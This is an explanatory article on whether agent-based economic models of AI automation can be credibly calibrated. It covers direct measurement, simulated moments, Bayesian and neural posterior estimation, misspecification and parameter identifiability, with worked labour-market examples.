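# Can agent-based economic models of AI automation be credibly calibrated?

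## What an agent-based model of an economy is, and what it means to calibrate one

An agent-based model of an economy is a computer simulation of many separate households, workers and firms. Each follows rules, such as "raise the price when stock runs low". They hire and trade with one another, and the modeller adds up the results to get output, unemployment and prices. Economists have begun to use such models to study what happens when artificial intelligence (AI) takes over work that people now do, including how many jobs disappear, how fast output grows, and who owns the machines that produce it. The answers depend on the numbers inside the rules, and calibration means choosing values for those numbers. Some come from surveys and official statistics, but others describe an economy that does not exist yet. Much of the dispute over these models is about how well anyone can calibrate them.

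Axtell and Farmer (2025), in *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, a survey of some sixty years of this work, stress that aggregate outcomes emerge from the agents' interactions and are not specified in advance. Their best-known example is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1960s model of segregated cities. Households of two colours sit on a grid, and each is content if at least three of its eight neighbours share its colour. Discontented households move. After enough moves, the grid separates into large single-colour blocks, although no household prefers this.

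The general form is compact. In the notation of Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona (2024), in *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models*, each agent *i* has variables *x* that change over time (its cash, its job) and attributes *a* that do not (its sector, say). The economy as a whole has variables *y*, such as an interest rate, and constants *θ*, the parameters. The model is then a probability distribution P for today's state, given everything that came before:

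(all *x* today, *y* today) ~ P(all past *x*, past *y*; all *a*; *θ*)

Nothing on the left-hand side requires solving an equation for a balance point. The computer works out each period from the previous ones.

### One simulated month

Lengnick (2013), in *Agent-based macroeconomics*, built a deliberately small model economy of 1,000 households and 100 firms, with 21 working days in a month. It is simple enough to follow in full.

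Firms adjust wages at the start of each month. If a firm advertised a job last month and couldn't fill it, it raises its wage by a random amount of up to 1.9%. If it has kept every post filled for 24 months, it lowers its wage. Each firm then checks its inventory. If it holds less than a quarter of a month's sales, it opens a vacancy and considers a price rise of up to 2%. If it holds more than a full month's sales, it gives one worker a month's notice and considers a price cut. A firm can raise its price only while it is below 1.15 times the cost of production, and cut it only while it is above 1.025 times that cost.

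Next, households search for jobs and cheaper goods. An unemployed person visits up to five randomly chosen firms and takes a vacancy if the pay is good enough. A worker who is satisfied with her wage still visits another firm in one month out of ten, on average. Each household buys from only seven firms and occasionally replaces one with a competitor that is at least 1% cheaper. Each household then sets its budget for the month based on how much money it holds.

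Then, on each of the month's 21 days, every household goes to one of its seven shops to buy a day's worth of goods, trying elsewhere if that shop has run out, and every firm produces in proportion to its staff. On the last day, firms pay wages, keep a reserve worth a tenth of the wage bill, and distribute the rest to households as profit, in proportion to the money each already has. Households that spent the month out of work reduce the lowest wage they will accept by 10%. The program records employment, sales and average prices, and the next month starts from where this one ended.

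Employment in Lengnick's run rose and fell in irregular cycles, between 957 and 1,000 of the 1,000 households, although the program has no rule about recessions and no outside shocks.

Lengnick's model has no banks. *Implications of zero-growth economics analysed with an agent-based model* (Terry-Doyle and Barrett, 2025) includes them, and its simulation runs in quarterly instead of monthly steps. Firms that need cash for wages or new equipment apply for loans, and each bank lends more or less freely depending on how its capital compares with the level it considers safe. A firm that cannot cover its payments goes bankrupt. Its workers lose their jobs, its banks take the losses on its unpaid loans, and a bank that runs out of capital also fails. Credit therefore builds up in good times and contracts after a wave of bankruptcies. The model is stock-flow consistent, meaning that every payment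 has a payer and a receiver and every debt is somebody's asset.

Equilibrium models, the standard tool of economics, work differently. The modeller gives each household and firm a goal, derives its best choice at any given set of prices, and solves for the prices and quantities at which all those choices fit together. The solution supplies the prices, so nobody in the model has to find them by trial and error. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona credit this approach with transparency, fewer arbitrary assumptions, and a clear procedure for new situations, in which the agents optimise again. The agents can also differ from one another. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) uses an equilibrium model of automation in which households differ in wealth and skill, yet all of them optimise and prices clear the markets. The drawback of the method is what it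 has to assume about people's foresight and about markets. Axtell and Farmer see agent-based models mostly as a complement to equilibrium models, not a replacement.

Automation suits the agent-based approach for three reasons. First, workers differ, and a call-centre clerk whose job disappears can move into some occupations and not others. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona describe a 2021 model by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues that simulates these moves. In it, some occupations with a lower risk of automation end up with more unemployment than riskier ones, because their workers have fewer occupations to move to. Second, adjustment is slow, so the state an economy settles into after twenty years is a poor guide to its state in the third year. Third, markets can stay out of balance for a long time. Farmer gives an example from housing in *Quantitative agent-based models* (2025). At times during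 the American bubble of the 2000s, buyers outnumbered sellers by more than ten to one, and after the crash the ratio reversed. A labour market with far more applicants than vacancies is out of balance in the same way.

Lengnick names as the method's major weakness how much freedom the modeller has in choosing the agents, their rules and the structure of the markets. Even his minimal economy has more than fifteen adjustable numbers, including how many firms an unemployed person visits, which he sets at five.

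### Calibration, estimation and validation

The simplest way to calibrate a parameter, and the first that Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona describe, is to look up its value. For example, housing records may show the percentage by which sellers cut the asking price of a flat after two months without a sale. If modellers can't find a value this way, they borrow one from earlier studies or from experts. If nobody has measured it, they adjust the parameter until the simulated economy resembles the real one.

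*Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?* (2026) simulates how AI affects pay, starting with a workforce drawn to match China's 2020 census. In the simulated workforce, 21.7% are aged 20 to 29, close to the census target of 22.0%. The study, like many modellers, calls this step calibration, but Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona would call it initialisation because it sets the agents' characteristics rather than a parameter. This match concerns only the workers' characteristics at the start of the simulation and doesn't test how the model represents AI's later effect on their wages.

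Estimation is calibration by a stated statistical procedure that also reports how uncertain the result is. Suppose a survey follows 10,000 workers for a month and 150 of them lose their jobs. The estimated monthly job-loss rate is 1.5%, and the usual formula for sampling error gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.3% to 1.7%. Calibration alone would set the rate to 1.5%. With the interval, a modeller can also run the simulation at both ends and check whether the conclusion changes. Authors often use "calibration" and "estimation" interchangeably, so it is worth checking whether a "calibrated" model comes with such a range.

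Validation means testing the finished model on evidence that wasn't used to set its parameters. Farmer's group did this with a model of the housing market in Washington, DC. They set each part separately from detailed records, taking household budgets from census data and sellers' behaviour from estate agents' listings, without looking at the price history they hoped to reproduce. They then ran the simulation from 1997 to 2010. It produced a bubble, but prices peaked too early and somewhat too high, and home ownership came out near 60% when the real figure was between 65% and 70%. This was a real test, though an easier one than a forecast made in 1997 would have been, because the group gave the model the actual interest rates, migration and mortgage terms of those years.

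Many papers skip this step without saying so. Choi and Choi (2026), in *Agent-Based modeling in financial markets*, object to the habit of calling a model "validated" because it reproduces patterns that its builders used to tune it. Such a match shows that the model is consistent with the data, but it isn't evidence that the model's assumptions are right.

### Five tests

A model can be credible in one respect and not in another, so it helps to split the question up. Choi and Choi do so for financial models with five layers of evidence, running from matched patterns to robust policy experiments. For models of AI automation the following five tests are convenient:

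1. The accounts balance and the code does what the modeller intended.
2. The model reproduces known regularities, such as unemployment rising in recessions.
3. The data pin down the parameters that matter for the conclusion.
4. The model predicts held-out data, which nobody used in fitting it, better than a simple benchmark does.
5. The model predicts the response to a change to which nobody fitted it.

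Software engineers call the check on code and accounts verification, and *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026), a simulation study of economic planning, rightly distinguishes it from validation. Verification is worth doing well. Farmer admits in a footnote that his group's large model of national economies is only "almost" stock-flow consistent, because they noticed after building it that nobody in the model was paying for the government's borrowing. By contrast, Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, reports an agent-based model of automation whose accounts balance to within the computer's rounding error, with 142 automated tests to confirm it. But passing such tests doesn't show that a model resembles a real economy, since a simulation in which unemployment fell in every recession could pass all 142.

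Reproducing regularities is therefore a separate achievement. Lengnick's small model economy reproduces several, including the Beveridge curve, the tendency of vacancies to be scarce when unemployment is high. In Wossnig's model, the richest 1% hold about 24% of wealth, in line with advanced economies. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona treat such matches as a minimum requirement, since a model with many parameters can easily fit a few facts. Choi and Choi, following earlier work by Guerini and Moneta, add that many causal structures generate the same statistical patterns.

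A model can match the data well and still leave its parameters undetermined. If 1% of employed workers lose their jobs each month and 19% of the unemployed find one, unemployment settles at 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. If both rates double, to 2% and 38%, unemployment still settles at 5%, so a modeller who matches only average unemployment cannot tell the two economies apart. After a wave of layoffs, however, a fifth of the excess unemployment disappears each month in the first economy and two fifths in the second. Matching average unemployment is therefore not enough to estimate how long workers displaced by AI would stay unemployed.

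Wossnig's model has a gap of this kind in one of its central numbers, the share of the value produced in cognitive work that the owner of the AI keeps as pure profit. Wossnig sets it at a quarter and labels it illustrative. The leading AI companies were still losing money and had no such profits to measure, so he used evidence on price markups in other industries as a guide. Neither the model's balanced books nor its realistic distribution of wealth helps determine this share. To his credit, Wossnig presents the results as rankings of policies that hold under stated assumptions, not as forecasts.

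A model can predict badly even when the data determine its parameters precisely. With enough data, a straight line fitted to a curve will have a very precisely estimated slope, but it will still miss the curve when extended. An economic model with the wrong structure can fail in the same way, and one with many free parameters can also fit random noise that never recurs. This is why a model needs to be tested on data that weren't used to fit it and compared with a simple benchmark, such as the assumption that unemployment next month will equal unemployment this month. That assumption is usually close, so a model that gets unemployment "about right" may be no improvement on it. According to Choi and Choi, many published agent-based models have never faced such a test.

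A model that forecasts well in ordinary times can still fail when policy or circumstances change, because people change their behaviour and rules fitted to the old behaviour stop working. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas. In Lengnick's model, unemployed people lower their wage demands by 10% a month, but if a whole occupation vanished, real people might retrain or retire instead. Choi and Choi call predicting the effect of a new policy the most demanding goal, since nobody can observe what would have happened under the alternative. Modellers therefore rely on past episodes in which something comparable changed.

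A model can sometimes predict such a change even though its builders guessed some of the parameters. In May 2020 Farmer's colleagues forecast that the pandemic would cut British output by 21.5% in the second quarter, and the eventual figure was 22.1%. They had no earlier pandemic to fit the model to and filled several gaps with educated guesses, but the result hardly depended on those guesses. The forecast depended mostly on things they had measured or could look up, such as which industries supply which others, how much stock each one holds, and which jobs people could do from home. Its success is therefore good evidence about how a shock travels between industries, but much weaker evidence about rules of behaviour. Farmer himself remarks that this was in a sense not an agent-based model, because no agent in it makes decisions.

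## How parameter values are set: direct measurement, simulated moments and neural estimation

A model with only two parameters shows what setting their values involves. Every month, each employed person loses her job with probability *s*, and each unemployed person finds one with probability *f*. Once the unemployment rate *u* has stopped changing, as many people lose jobs each month as find them:

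s(1 − u) = f u, and therefore u = s/(s + f)

Suppose official statistics put long-run unemployment at 4%, and a household survey shows that 24% of unemployed people find work each month. The survey gives the job-finding rate *f* directly. The modeller then chooses the job-loss rate *s* that makes the model reproduce 4% unemployment, which is 0.24 × 0.04/0.96 = 0.01, or 1% a month. Without the survey, any pair of rates in which *f* is 24 times *s* would fit the unemployment rate equally well.

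Workers in this model don't affect one another, so a line of algebra is enough. In Lengnick's small economy, a person's chance of finding a job depends on how many firms have vacancies. Vacancies depend on last month's sales, and sales depend on how many people had wages to spend. Nobody can write down a formula for *u* in that economy, so the modeller has to set any parameter they can't measure or borrow by running the simulation and comparing its output with data.

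### Measuring and borrowing

In *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model*, Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues (2024) simulate each of the 38 OECD countries in quarterly steps, with one simulated firm or household standing for 1,000 real ones. The OECD's input-output tables show which industries buy from which. Firms' balance sheets come from company accounts, and households' income, wealth and debt come from surveys. Tax rates come straight from World Bank data, and are easy to set because governments publish them and they mean the same thing inside the model as outside.

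Some modellers set many of their parameters by measurement alone. Platt (2019), in *A Comparison of Economic Agent-Based Model Calibration Methods*, mentions a fairly simple model called CATS in which almost every parameter comes from data. The Austrian model on which Wiese and colleagues built has no free parameters, since its makers took each one from data or estimated it from time series. A major advantage of a measured value is that it doesn't depend on the rest of the model being right. If the simulated credit market is badly designed, the measured tax rate is still correct, but a parameter tuned to fit the data will absorb some of the error.

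Borrowing parameter values is more common. Wiese and colleagues compared eleven macroeconomic agent-based models or families of models, including their own, and found a formal calibration procedure for only four. In most papers, the modellers chose values that seemed reasonable or took them from other studies. Most of these models still reproduce the usual stylised facts. Even the pandemic model that came close to matching the fall in British output relied on educated guesses by the economist John Muellbauer for its changes in household spending, as Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona report.

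A parameter value taken from another source has to match the model's time step and definitions, and mismatches are easy to miss. For example, converting the monthly rates above to quarterly ones gives 2.3% and 55.5%, not triple the monthly values (3% and 72%), because some people who lose a job in January have another by March. Unemployment settles at 4% with either pair, so the mistake doesn't show up there. But after a wave of layoffs, the tripled rates remove 75% of the excess unemployment within a quarter, while the correct rates remove 58%. Similarly, a job-finding rate from a survey of people actively looking for work is too high for a model that counts everyone without a job as unemployed.

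### Why the usual statistical method is unavailable

Some parameters appear in no dataset, such as how far a firm that is short of staff cuts back its production plans. Wiese and colleagues estimate this parameter at 0.53 for Austria, on a scale where 0 means the firm plans for the demand it expects and ignores its workforce, and 1 means it plans no more than its staff can make. At 0.53, a firm that expects to sell 100 units and has staff for 80 plans at most about 89.

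Statisticians would normally estimate such a number with the likelihood, the probability that the model produces exactly the observed data for given parameter values. For simple models, a formula gives this probability. In the earlier example of 150 job losses among 10,000 workers, the binomial formula gives the probability of that count for any *s*, and the best estimate is the *s* that makes this probability largest.

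Calculating the likelihood for an agent-based model would mean adding up the probabilities of every course of events that could have led to the observed data. In Lengnick's model, one unemployed person visits up to five of 100 firms, and there are about 75 million ways to choose five. For ten unemployed people in one month, there are already nearly 10^79 combinations. *Black-box Bayesian inference for economic agent-based models* (Dyer, Cannon and colleagues, 2022) describes the likelihood as defined only implicitly by the software. Researchers can run the program to produce outputs, but they can't calculate the probability of a particular output in a reasonable time. Except for a few very simple agent-based models, estimation therefore has to rely on simulated runs.

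### The simulated method of moments

The oldest widely used way of doing this goes as follows.

1. Choose some moments, such as average unemployment, and compute them from the real data. Call the list m_data.
2. Pick a candidate set of parameter values θ.
3. Run the model at θ many times, compute the same moments in each run, and average them to get m_sim(θ).
4. Measure the mismatch with a single number: J(θ) = (m_data − m_sim(θ))' W (m_data − m_sim(θ)).
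5. Try other candidates, and keep the θ with the smallest J.

The prime mark turns a column of gaps into a row, so the product is one number. W is a table of weights. If every moment gets the same weight, J is the sum of the squared gaps.

Equal weights can mislead because they ignore how precisely each moment is measured. In the two-parameter labour market, where the data give u = 4% and f = 24%, the candidate s = 0.02 and f = 0.30 produces unemployment of 6.25%, so the gaps are 2.25 and 6 percentage points. With equal weights, the gap in job finding makes up 88% of J. But if the unemployment rate comes from a large survey with a standard error of 0.2 points, and the job-finding rate from a small one with a standard error of 2 points, the model misses unemployment by eleven standard errors and job finding by only three. Weighting each squared gap by the inverse of its variance puts 93% of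 J on unemployment. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives the general rule for economic models, in which W is the inverse of the covariance matrix of the gaps. This also accounts for correlation between moments. Platt warns that inverting this matrix can be numerically unstable. That tends to happen when two moments carry nearly the same information.

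In this example W doesn't affect the estimates, because the two parameters can match the two moments exactly. It matters when the moments outnumber the parameters. Under the model, 19% of the unemployed would have been out of work for more than six months (0.76 to the sixth power). If the real figure were 25%, no *f* could match both that and the monthly job-finding rate of 24%, and W would determine which of the two the model misses by more.

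Step 3 calls for many runs because chance affects each of them. The random seed is the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, and a different seed gives a different history. With 1,000 simulated workers, s = 0.01 and f = 0.24, unemployment in any one month varies around 4% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points by chance alone. A search that compared single runs would mistake some of this noise for effects of the parameters. Averaging over 100 independent runs cuts the standard deviation to 0.06 points. The financial-market calibration in *A simple learning agent interacting with an agent-based market model* (2022) used five seeds for each candidate, though the paper acknowledges that far more would be ideal. It reused the same five for every candidate, so differences in J depended less on chance. Platt (2019), in *Bayesian Estimation of Economic Simulation Models Using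 Neural Networks*, used 100 seeds.

This can take a lot of computing time. Ten parameters at ten values each make 10^10 combinations. At one second a run and 100 seeds a combination, trying them all would take one processor about 32,000 years. Modellers therefore search selectively. In particle swarm optimisation, for instance, a group of candidates moves through the space of possible values, each drawn towards the best points found so far. Another approach replaces the slow model with a surrogate, a fast statistical approximation fitted to a limited number of runs of the original model. *Machine learning-assisted calibration of Agent-based Models* (2026) combines a surrogate with two such search methods. None of these methods guarantees finding the lowest J, and a search can get stuck at a local minimum.

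A further drawback, which Dyer and colleagues stress, is that the method returns only a single best set of parameter values. To learn how uncertain those values are, a modeller has to do extra work, such as repeating the whole search on resampled data.

### Approximate Bayesian computation

Bayesian methods return a range of values from the start. The modeller begins with a prior, a probability distribution that says which parameter values are plausible before anyone looks at the data. Bayes's theorem combines it with the likelihood to give the posterior, which says how plausible each value is afterwards. Since the likelihood is out of reach, approximate Bayesian computation puts a simple test in its place:

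1. Draw parameter values at random from the prior.
2. Run the model with them.
3. Compute summary statistics of the run and their distance from the same statistics in the real data.
4. Keep the draw if the distance is below a chosen tolerance, and otherwise throw it away.
5. Repeat until enough draws have survived. Their spread approximates the posterior.

Suppose the prior for the two-parameter model allows any *s* up to 5% and any *f* up to 50%, all equally likely, and the modeller keeps draws that produce unemployment within 0.2 percentage points of 4% and job finding within one percentage point of 24%. Even without noise from the random seeds, only about one draw in 1,200 is accepted, so 1,000 accepted draws take 1.2 million simulations. A wider tolerance saves time but gives a less precise estimate. Each extra parameter or statistic makes acceptance rarer. Dyer and colleagues say the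 older Bayesian methods usually need many hundreds of thousands of simulations, too many for a large economic model.

### Platt's test of the methods

Almost no studies had compared these methods directly when Platt did so in 2019. Platt chose parameter values, ran a model with them to create artificial data, and checked how closely each method recovered the values. This avoids a problem with real data, where a poor fit could come from either the method or the model.

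Platt tested several methods, including the simulated method of moments and two newer ones that compare patterns in the whole series instead of a few moments. Platt ran each of these three with two search procedures and compared them with a Bayesian method by Grazzini and colleagues. The Bayesian method pools the values from many runs at one candidate set of parameter values into a smooth histogram, then uses it to estimate how probable the observed values are. This is crude because it ignores the order of the observations, so shuffling the months of an unemployment series would not change the result.

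The Bayesian method was crude, but its estimates came closest to the true values for five of the seven parameter sets tested across four simple models. A rival came closer on a sixth, but Platt attributed this to a lucky starting point in the search. The Bayesian method's margin was sometimes large, as in a test with five unknown parameters, where its error was 0.17 and the best rival's was 0.65.

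Simulated moments failed on data from a random walk whose volatility rose from 0.1 to 0.2 partway through. The search worked, since both procedures agreed on where J was smallest, but the estimate put both volatilities at 1, the upper limit of the permitted range. Platt attributes the error to computing moments over the whole series, which works badly when different parts of it behave differently. An employment series that starts before firms adopt AI and ends after it could contain a similar break.

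None of those four models is strictly agent-based. Three are ordinary statistical models of time series. The fourth, a 1998 model of stock-market traders by Brock and Hommes, tracks the shares of a few trader types, and Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona exclude it from their definition of agent-based models because it has no separate individuals. Platt's last test did use an agent-based model, of the British housing market, with about 100 parameters. The Bayesian method still did well when four of them were unknown. With 19 unknown, it estimated eleven to within 15% of the explored range, which Platt counts as reasonable, and missed the other eight. Five of those were off by more than 35% of the range, which is no better than guessing, since two random points in a range are on average a third of it apart.

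Platt used only one of the housing model's output series, so more data might have helped. On the other hand, the artificial data came from the same model Platt was fitting, which made the test easier than fitting a real economy. The ranking of the methods is also less certain than it seemed in 2019. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona cite a later comparison by Carrella, across 41 models, in which no method was clearly best. They conclude that the choice of summary statistics deserves more attention than it gets, because it strongly influences which parameters the data can determine.

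### Neural posterior estimation

Platt's second paper improved on the histogram by training a neural network to predict each simulated value from the three before it, so that the order of events counts. The estimates became more accurate, but the procedure needs a newly trained network, and 100 runs to train it on, for every candidate. Neural posterior estimation trains once for all candidates:

1. Draw many sets of parameter values θ from the prior.
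2. Run the model once with each, which gives a large collection of pairs (θ, x), where x is the simulated data.
3. Train a neural network that takes in x and returns a probability distribution q(θ | x) over the parameter values.
4. Feed the observed data into the trained network. The distribution that comes out is the estimated posterior.

Training minimises the average of −log q(θ | x) over all the pairs, which heavily penalises the network for giving a low probability to the parameter values that produced a run. In the two-parameter example, the network would be trained on thousands of simulated labour markets, along with the *s* and *f* behind each. Given 4% unemployment and 24% job finding, it should return a distribution concentrated around *s* = 0.01 and *f* = 0.24. Unlike approximate Bayesian computation, the method uses every run, including those that look nothing like the real data.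 Dyer and colleagues found that it typically gives more accurate results than the common alternatives, with far fewer simulations.

Wiese and colleagues used this method to estimate four of their seven free parameters, targeting the average growth rates of five series, including output and consumption, between 1990 and 2013. The other three parameters each switch a rule on or off. The team ran the estimation with a million samples for each of the eight on-off combinations and kept the one with the smallest error in forecasting output growth over the same years. In every country, that was the combination with all three rules off. The Austrian estimate of the staffing parameter is 0.53, with a posterior standard deviation of about 0.14. The estimate of the equivalent parameter for machinery is 0.18, with a standard deviation of about 0.17, so values near zero and around 0.35 are both plausible.

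Lopes Alves, Dyer and colleagues (2026) also applied neural estimation to a labour-market model in *Neural Network-Based Parameter Estimation of a Labour Market Agent-Based Model*, but they had to test it on data the model had generated.

Modellers can check such a network by drawing parameter values from the prior, simulating data with them, and counting how often the network's ranges contain those values. A 90% range should contain them about 90% of the time. Zhang, Li and Tang (2026), in *Adapting Neural Posterior Estimators for Simulation-Based Inference in Agent-Based Models*, trained a network on one version of a financial-market model, then ran this check on a version whose traders were quicker to switch strategies. For one parameter, the network's 90% ranges contained the true value only 83% of the time. Further training on 2,500 simulations of the new version, compared with 10,000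 in the original training, raised this to about 89%.

Whether updating a trained network works better than training a new one depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance between each network's posterior and an accurate reference. On the Brock-Hommes model, the median distance was 0.14 for the updated networks and 0.71 for a network trained from scratch on the same 2,500 runs. On a model of asset prices with no agents, the figures were 0.22 and 0.23, so the earlier training made almost no difference. Someone who adds a retraining subsidy to a model of automation should therefore expect to run new simulations, and can't assume that the old network still gives valid ranges.

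The same three researchers, Zhang, Li and Tang (2026), have also tried to reduce the computing needed for the simulations. In *Simulation-Efficient Double-Flow Neural Posterior Estimation for Agent-Based Models*, they ran the Brock-Hommes model 1,000 times instead of 10,000 and had a second network generate artificial summaries of the other 9,000 runs. Total computing time fell from 65 minutes to 10 in one setting of the model and from 68 to 16 in another. Typical accuracy improved in the first setting. In the second, the average error fell but the median didn't. When they added artificial data while holding everything else fixed, it helped in nine out of ten trials in the first setting and hurt in eight out of ten in the second.

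This result comes from one small model, with one simulated dataset per setting, so it's too early to count on the same reduction in runs elsewhere. The reduction would matter most for slow models. If a single run takes a minute, 10,000 runs take about a week and 1,000 take about 17 hours.

### When no parameter values fit

All of these methods assume that some setting of the model could have produced the data. Suppose unemployment jumps from 4% to 14% in one month. With *s* capped at 5%, the two-parameter model can't raise unemployment by more than 4.8 points in a month, so no setting the prior allows can reproduce the jump. A modeller using simulated moments that include the largest monthly rise will notice that J stays large however long the search runs. Approximate Bayesian computation rejects every draw. But a neural network still returns a distribution, which may look as precise as any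 other.

The network is trained only on simulated data. *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (2026) describes the case in which no parameter values bring the simulated summaries close to the observed ones. The real data then probably lie where training runs were sparse or absent, and the network's ranges can no longer be trusted to contain the true values as often as they should. Flexible networks also tend to overfit the simulations they train on, according to *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026), so bad simulations lead to poor predictions on real data. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) calls the result a "silent failure" and gives a storm-surge example, in which a network faced with a rare Category 5 hurricane can confidently pick parameters that underestimate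 the peak.

Earlier studies cited in *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) show that even a moderate mismatch harms both the estimates and their stated uncertainty. *Effortless, Simulation-Efficient Bayesian Inference using Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) reports a simple test of estimating the centre of a cloud of points. A standard network and a newer kind of estimator both got steadily worse as the assumptions moved away from the truth, and a wrong prior did more damage than a wrong model of the data. This is a concern for anyone modelling AI, because priors about future behaviour rest on little evidence.

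Comparing the real data directly with the training runs can reveal the problem, by showing whether the real values fall inside the range that the model produces. Checking the network on simulated data, as described above, can't reveal it, because the test data come from the same model. If the real values fall outside that range, the modeller can drop the features of the data that the model cannot reproduce, use a fitting rule that gives outlying observations less influence, or add an explicit error term for the gap between model and reality. Each remedy makes the estimates less sensitive to the mismatch, but the model still can't produce a ten-point jump.

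Summarising the data before estimation can hide a model's misfit. Suppose unemployment is 4% for six months of a year and 14% for the other six. The average is 9%, which the two-parameter model matches with f = 0.24 and s = 0.024. A modeller who fits only the year's averages gets J = 0, plenty of accepted draws and a well-behaved network, even though unemployment in the model stays at 9% all year.

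## When different parameter values fit the data equally well

A model may match the data exactly at more than one set of parameter values, so even a perfect fit does not show that the parameters are right. Parameters are identified when the data single out one set. *Back to square one* (Canova and Sala, 2006) gives two requirements for identification when a modeller minimises a mismatch such as J. J must have a single lowest point, and it must rise steeply enough in every direction away from that point. Calibration can finish without meeting either requirement. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona describe it as finding a value that makes the model match the data, whether or not the value is correct.

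### Four ways identification fails

Di Molfetta (2016), in *On parameter identifiability problem in Agent Based economical models*, takes four kinds of identification failure from Canova and Sala's work on equilibrium models and asks what they mean for agent-based models.

J may have several equally low points. Suppose a modeller fits the two-parameter labour market to two facts: 0.96% of the labour force loses a job each month, and a quarter of any excess unemployment disappears each month. A job-loss rate *s* of 0.01 and a job-finding rate *f* of 0.24 reproduce both. So do *s* = 0.24 and *f* = 0.01, because swapping the two rates changes neither fact. Unemployment is 4% with the first pair and 96% with the second. Anyone would reject 96% on sight, but a search that starts near the second pair will settle on it because it fits both facts perfectly.

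Common sense doesn't always help us choose between explanations that fit equally well. Canova and Sala compare an equation in which output depends on its own past value with one in which it depends only on what people expect output to be in the next period. After a shock, both can produce exactly the same path back to normal. Responses to past shocks therefore can't show which equation holds, even though a credible announcement about next year could move output today only if the second is right.

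A parameter may also have no effect on the fit. Canova and Sala give the example of a model of output, inflation and the interest rate, in which three parameters set how strongly people and the central bank react to what they expect. Shocks in this model last only one period, so everyone always expects the next period to be normal, and the strength of their reaction to expectations never matters. J is therefore the same for any values of those three parameters.

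Parameters may affect the fit only in combination. If average unemployment is the only target, for example, only the ratio of the two rates *s* and *f* matters, so *s* = 0.01 with *f* = 0.24 and *s* = 0.02 with *f* = 0.48 both give 4%. But the two pairs imply different recoveries from a wave of layoffs. Each month, a fraction 1 − *s* − *f* of the previous month's excess unemployment remains, which is 75% with the lower rates and 50% with the higher ones. If the layoffs put 6 out of every 100 workers out of a job, the lower rates imply a total of 24 extra worker-months of unemployment per 100 workers, and the higher rates imply 12.

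Real economies differ by more than this. Blanchard and Portugal (2001), in *What Hides Behind an Unemployment Rate*, found similar unemployment rates in Portugal and the United States, although unemployment spells lasted three times as long in Portugal and the flow of workers into unemployment was a third as large. They suggest that strong employment protection in Portugal explains the difference. In an earlier working paper, they put the average rate at about 6.5% in both countries over 15 years. In the two-parameter model, monthly job-finding rates of 30% in the United States and 10% in Portugal would produce this difference in duration. With a long-run unemployment rate of 6.5%, half of any excess above that rate would then disappear in 1.8 months in the United States and 6.1 months in Portugal.

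Finally, J can have a single lowest point and still be nearly flat around it. Canova and Sala generated artificial data from a textbook growth model in which 2.5% of capital wears out each period and people value next period's consumption at 0.985 of today's. When they tried other values, the mismatch barely changed along a line from 0.5% and 0.975 to 3% and 0.99. Values between 0.8 and 1 for the persistence of technology shocks also fitted about equally well, although about half of a shock fades within three periods at 0.8 and none of it ever fades at 1.

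Modellers often respond by fixing the poorly identified parameter at a value from the literature and estimating the others. Canova and Sala show that this can distort the other estimates. In the labour market, a modeller who borrows a job-loss rate of 2% from another country and then fits *f* to 4% unemployment will estimate *f* at 48% and fit the data perfectly. If the true rates are 1% and 24%, simulated workers return to employment twice as fast as real ones. Bayesian methods can also hide the problem. If the prior allows only job-loss rates between 0.9% and 1.1%, the posterior will be narrow too, but only because of the prior. Widening the prior exposes this, because the posterior widens with it.

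For equilibrium models that reduce to linear equations, economists can often check identification with algebra. Di Molfetta doubts that such methods carry over to agent-based models. Their equations exist only implicitly in the program, and J may jump or have no minimum. Even with the same parameter values, some models can settle into different states from different starting points. Modellers therefore have to look for flat directions by simulation.

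### Stiff and sloppy directions

The labour market has one combination of parameters that matters for average unemployment (the ratio of the rates) and one that doesn't (their overall level). Researchers who study larger models call the combinations that change the output a great deal stiff, and those that hardly change it sloppy. Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007), in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, made the distinction well known with an analysis of 17 models of processes inside cells. Naumann-Woleske, Knicker and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration of the Parameter Space in Macroeconomic Models*, applied it to economics. Their method has four steps:

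1. Choose a set of parameter values, run the model with many random seeds, and record the outputs.
2. Move each parameter slightly up and down, by about 10%, and run the model again.
3. For each pair of parameters *i* and *j*, multiply the relative change in output per unit change in ln θ_i by the same quantity for θ_j, and average over seeds, outputs and time. These averages form a square table, the Hessian matrix.
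4. Compute the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the table. Each eigenvector is a direction, a recipe for changing all the parameters together, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly the output responds.

Logarithms put an interest rate and a number of firms on the same footing, because the method then compares percentage changes.

In the labour market with average unemployment as the only output, a 1% rise in *s* raises unemployment by 0.96% of its value, and a 1% rise in *f* lowers it by as much. The Hessian is therefore

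H = 0.92 × [ 1  −1 ; −1  1 ]

with the semicolon separating its two rows. Its eigenvalues are 1.84, for raising one rate and lowering the other by the same percentage, and zero, for raising both together. If the modeller adds the job-finding rate as a second output, the smaller eigenvalue rises from zero to about 15% of the larger one, and the data can determine both parameters.

Results are rarely this good for larger models. In all but one of the 17 biological models, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest. The distance parameters can move in a direction before the output changes noticeably is proportional to one over the square root of that direction's eigenvalue, so they could generally move over 1,000 times as far in the sloppiest direction as in the stiffest. Most directions also mixed many parameters. *Revisiting the Excess Volatility Puzzle Through the Lens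 of the Chiarella Model* (2025) reports similar mixing in a model of financial markets fitted to four classes of assets.

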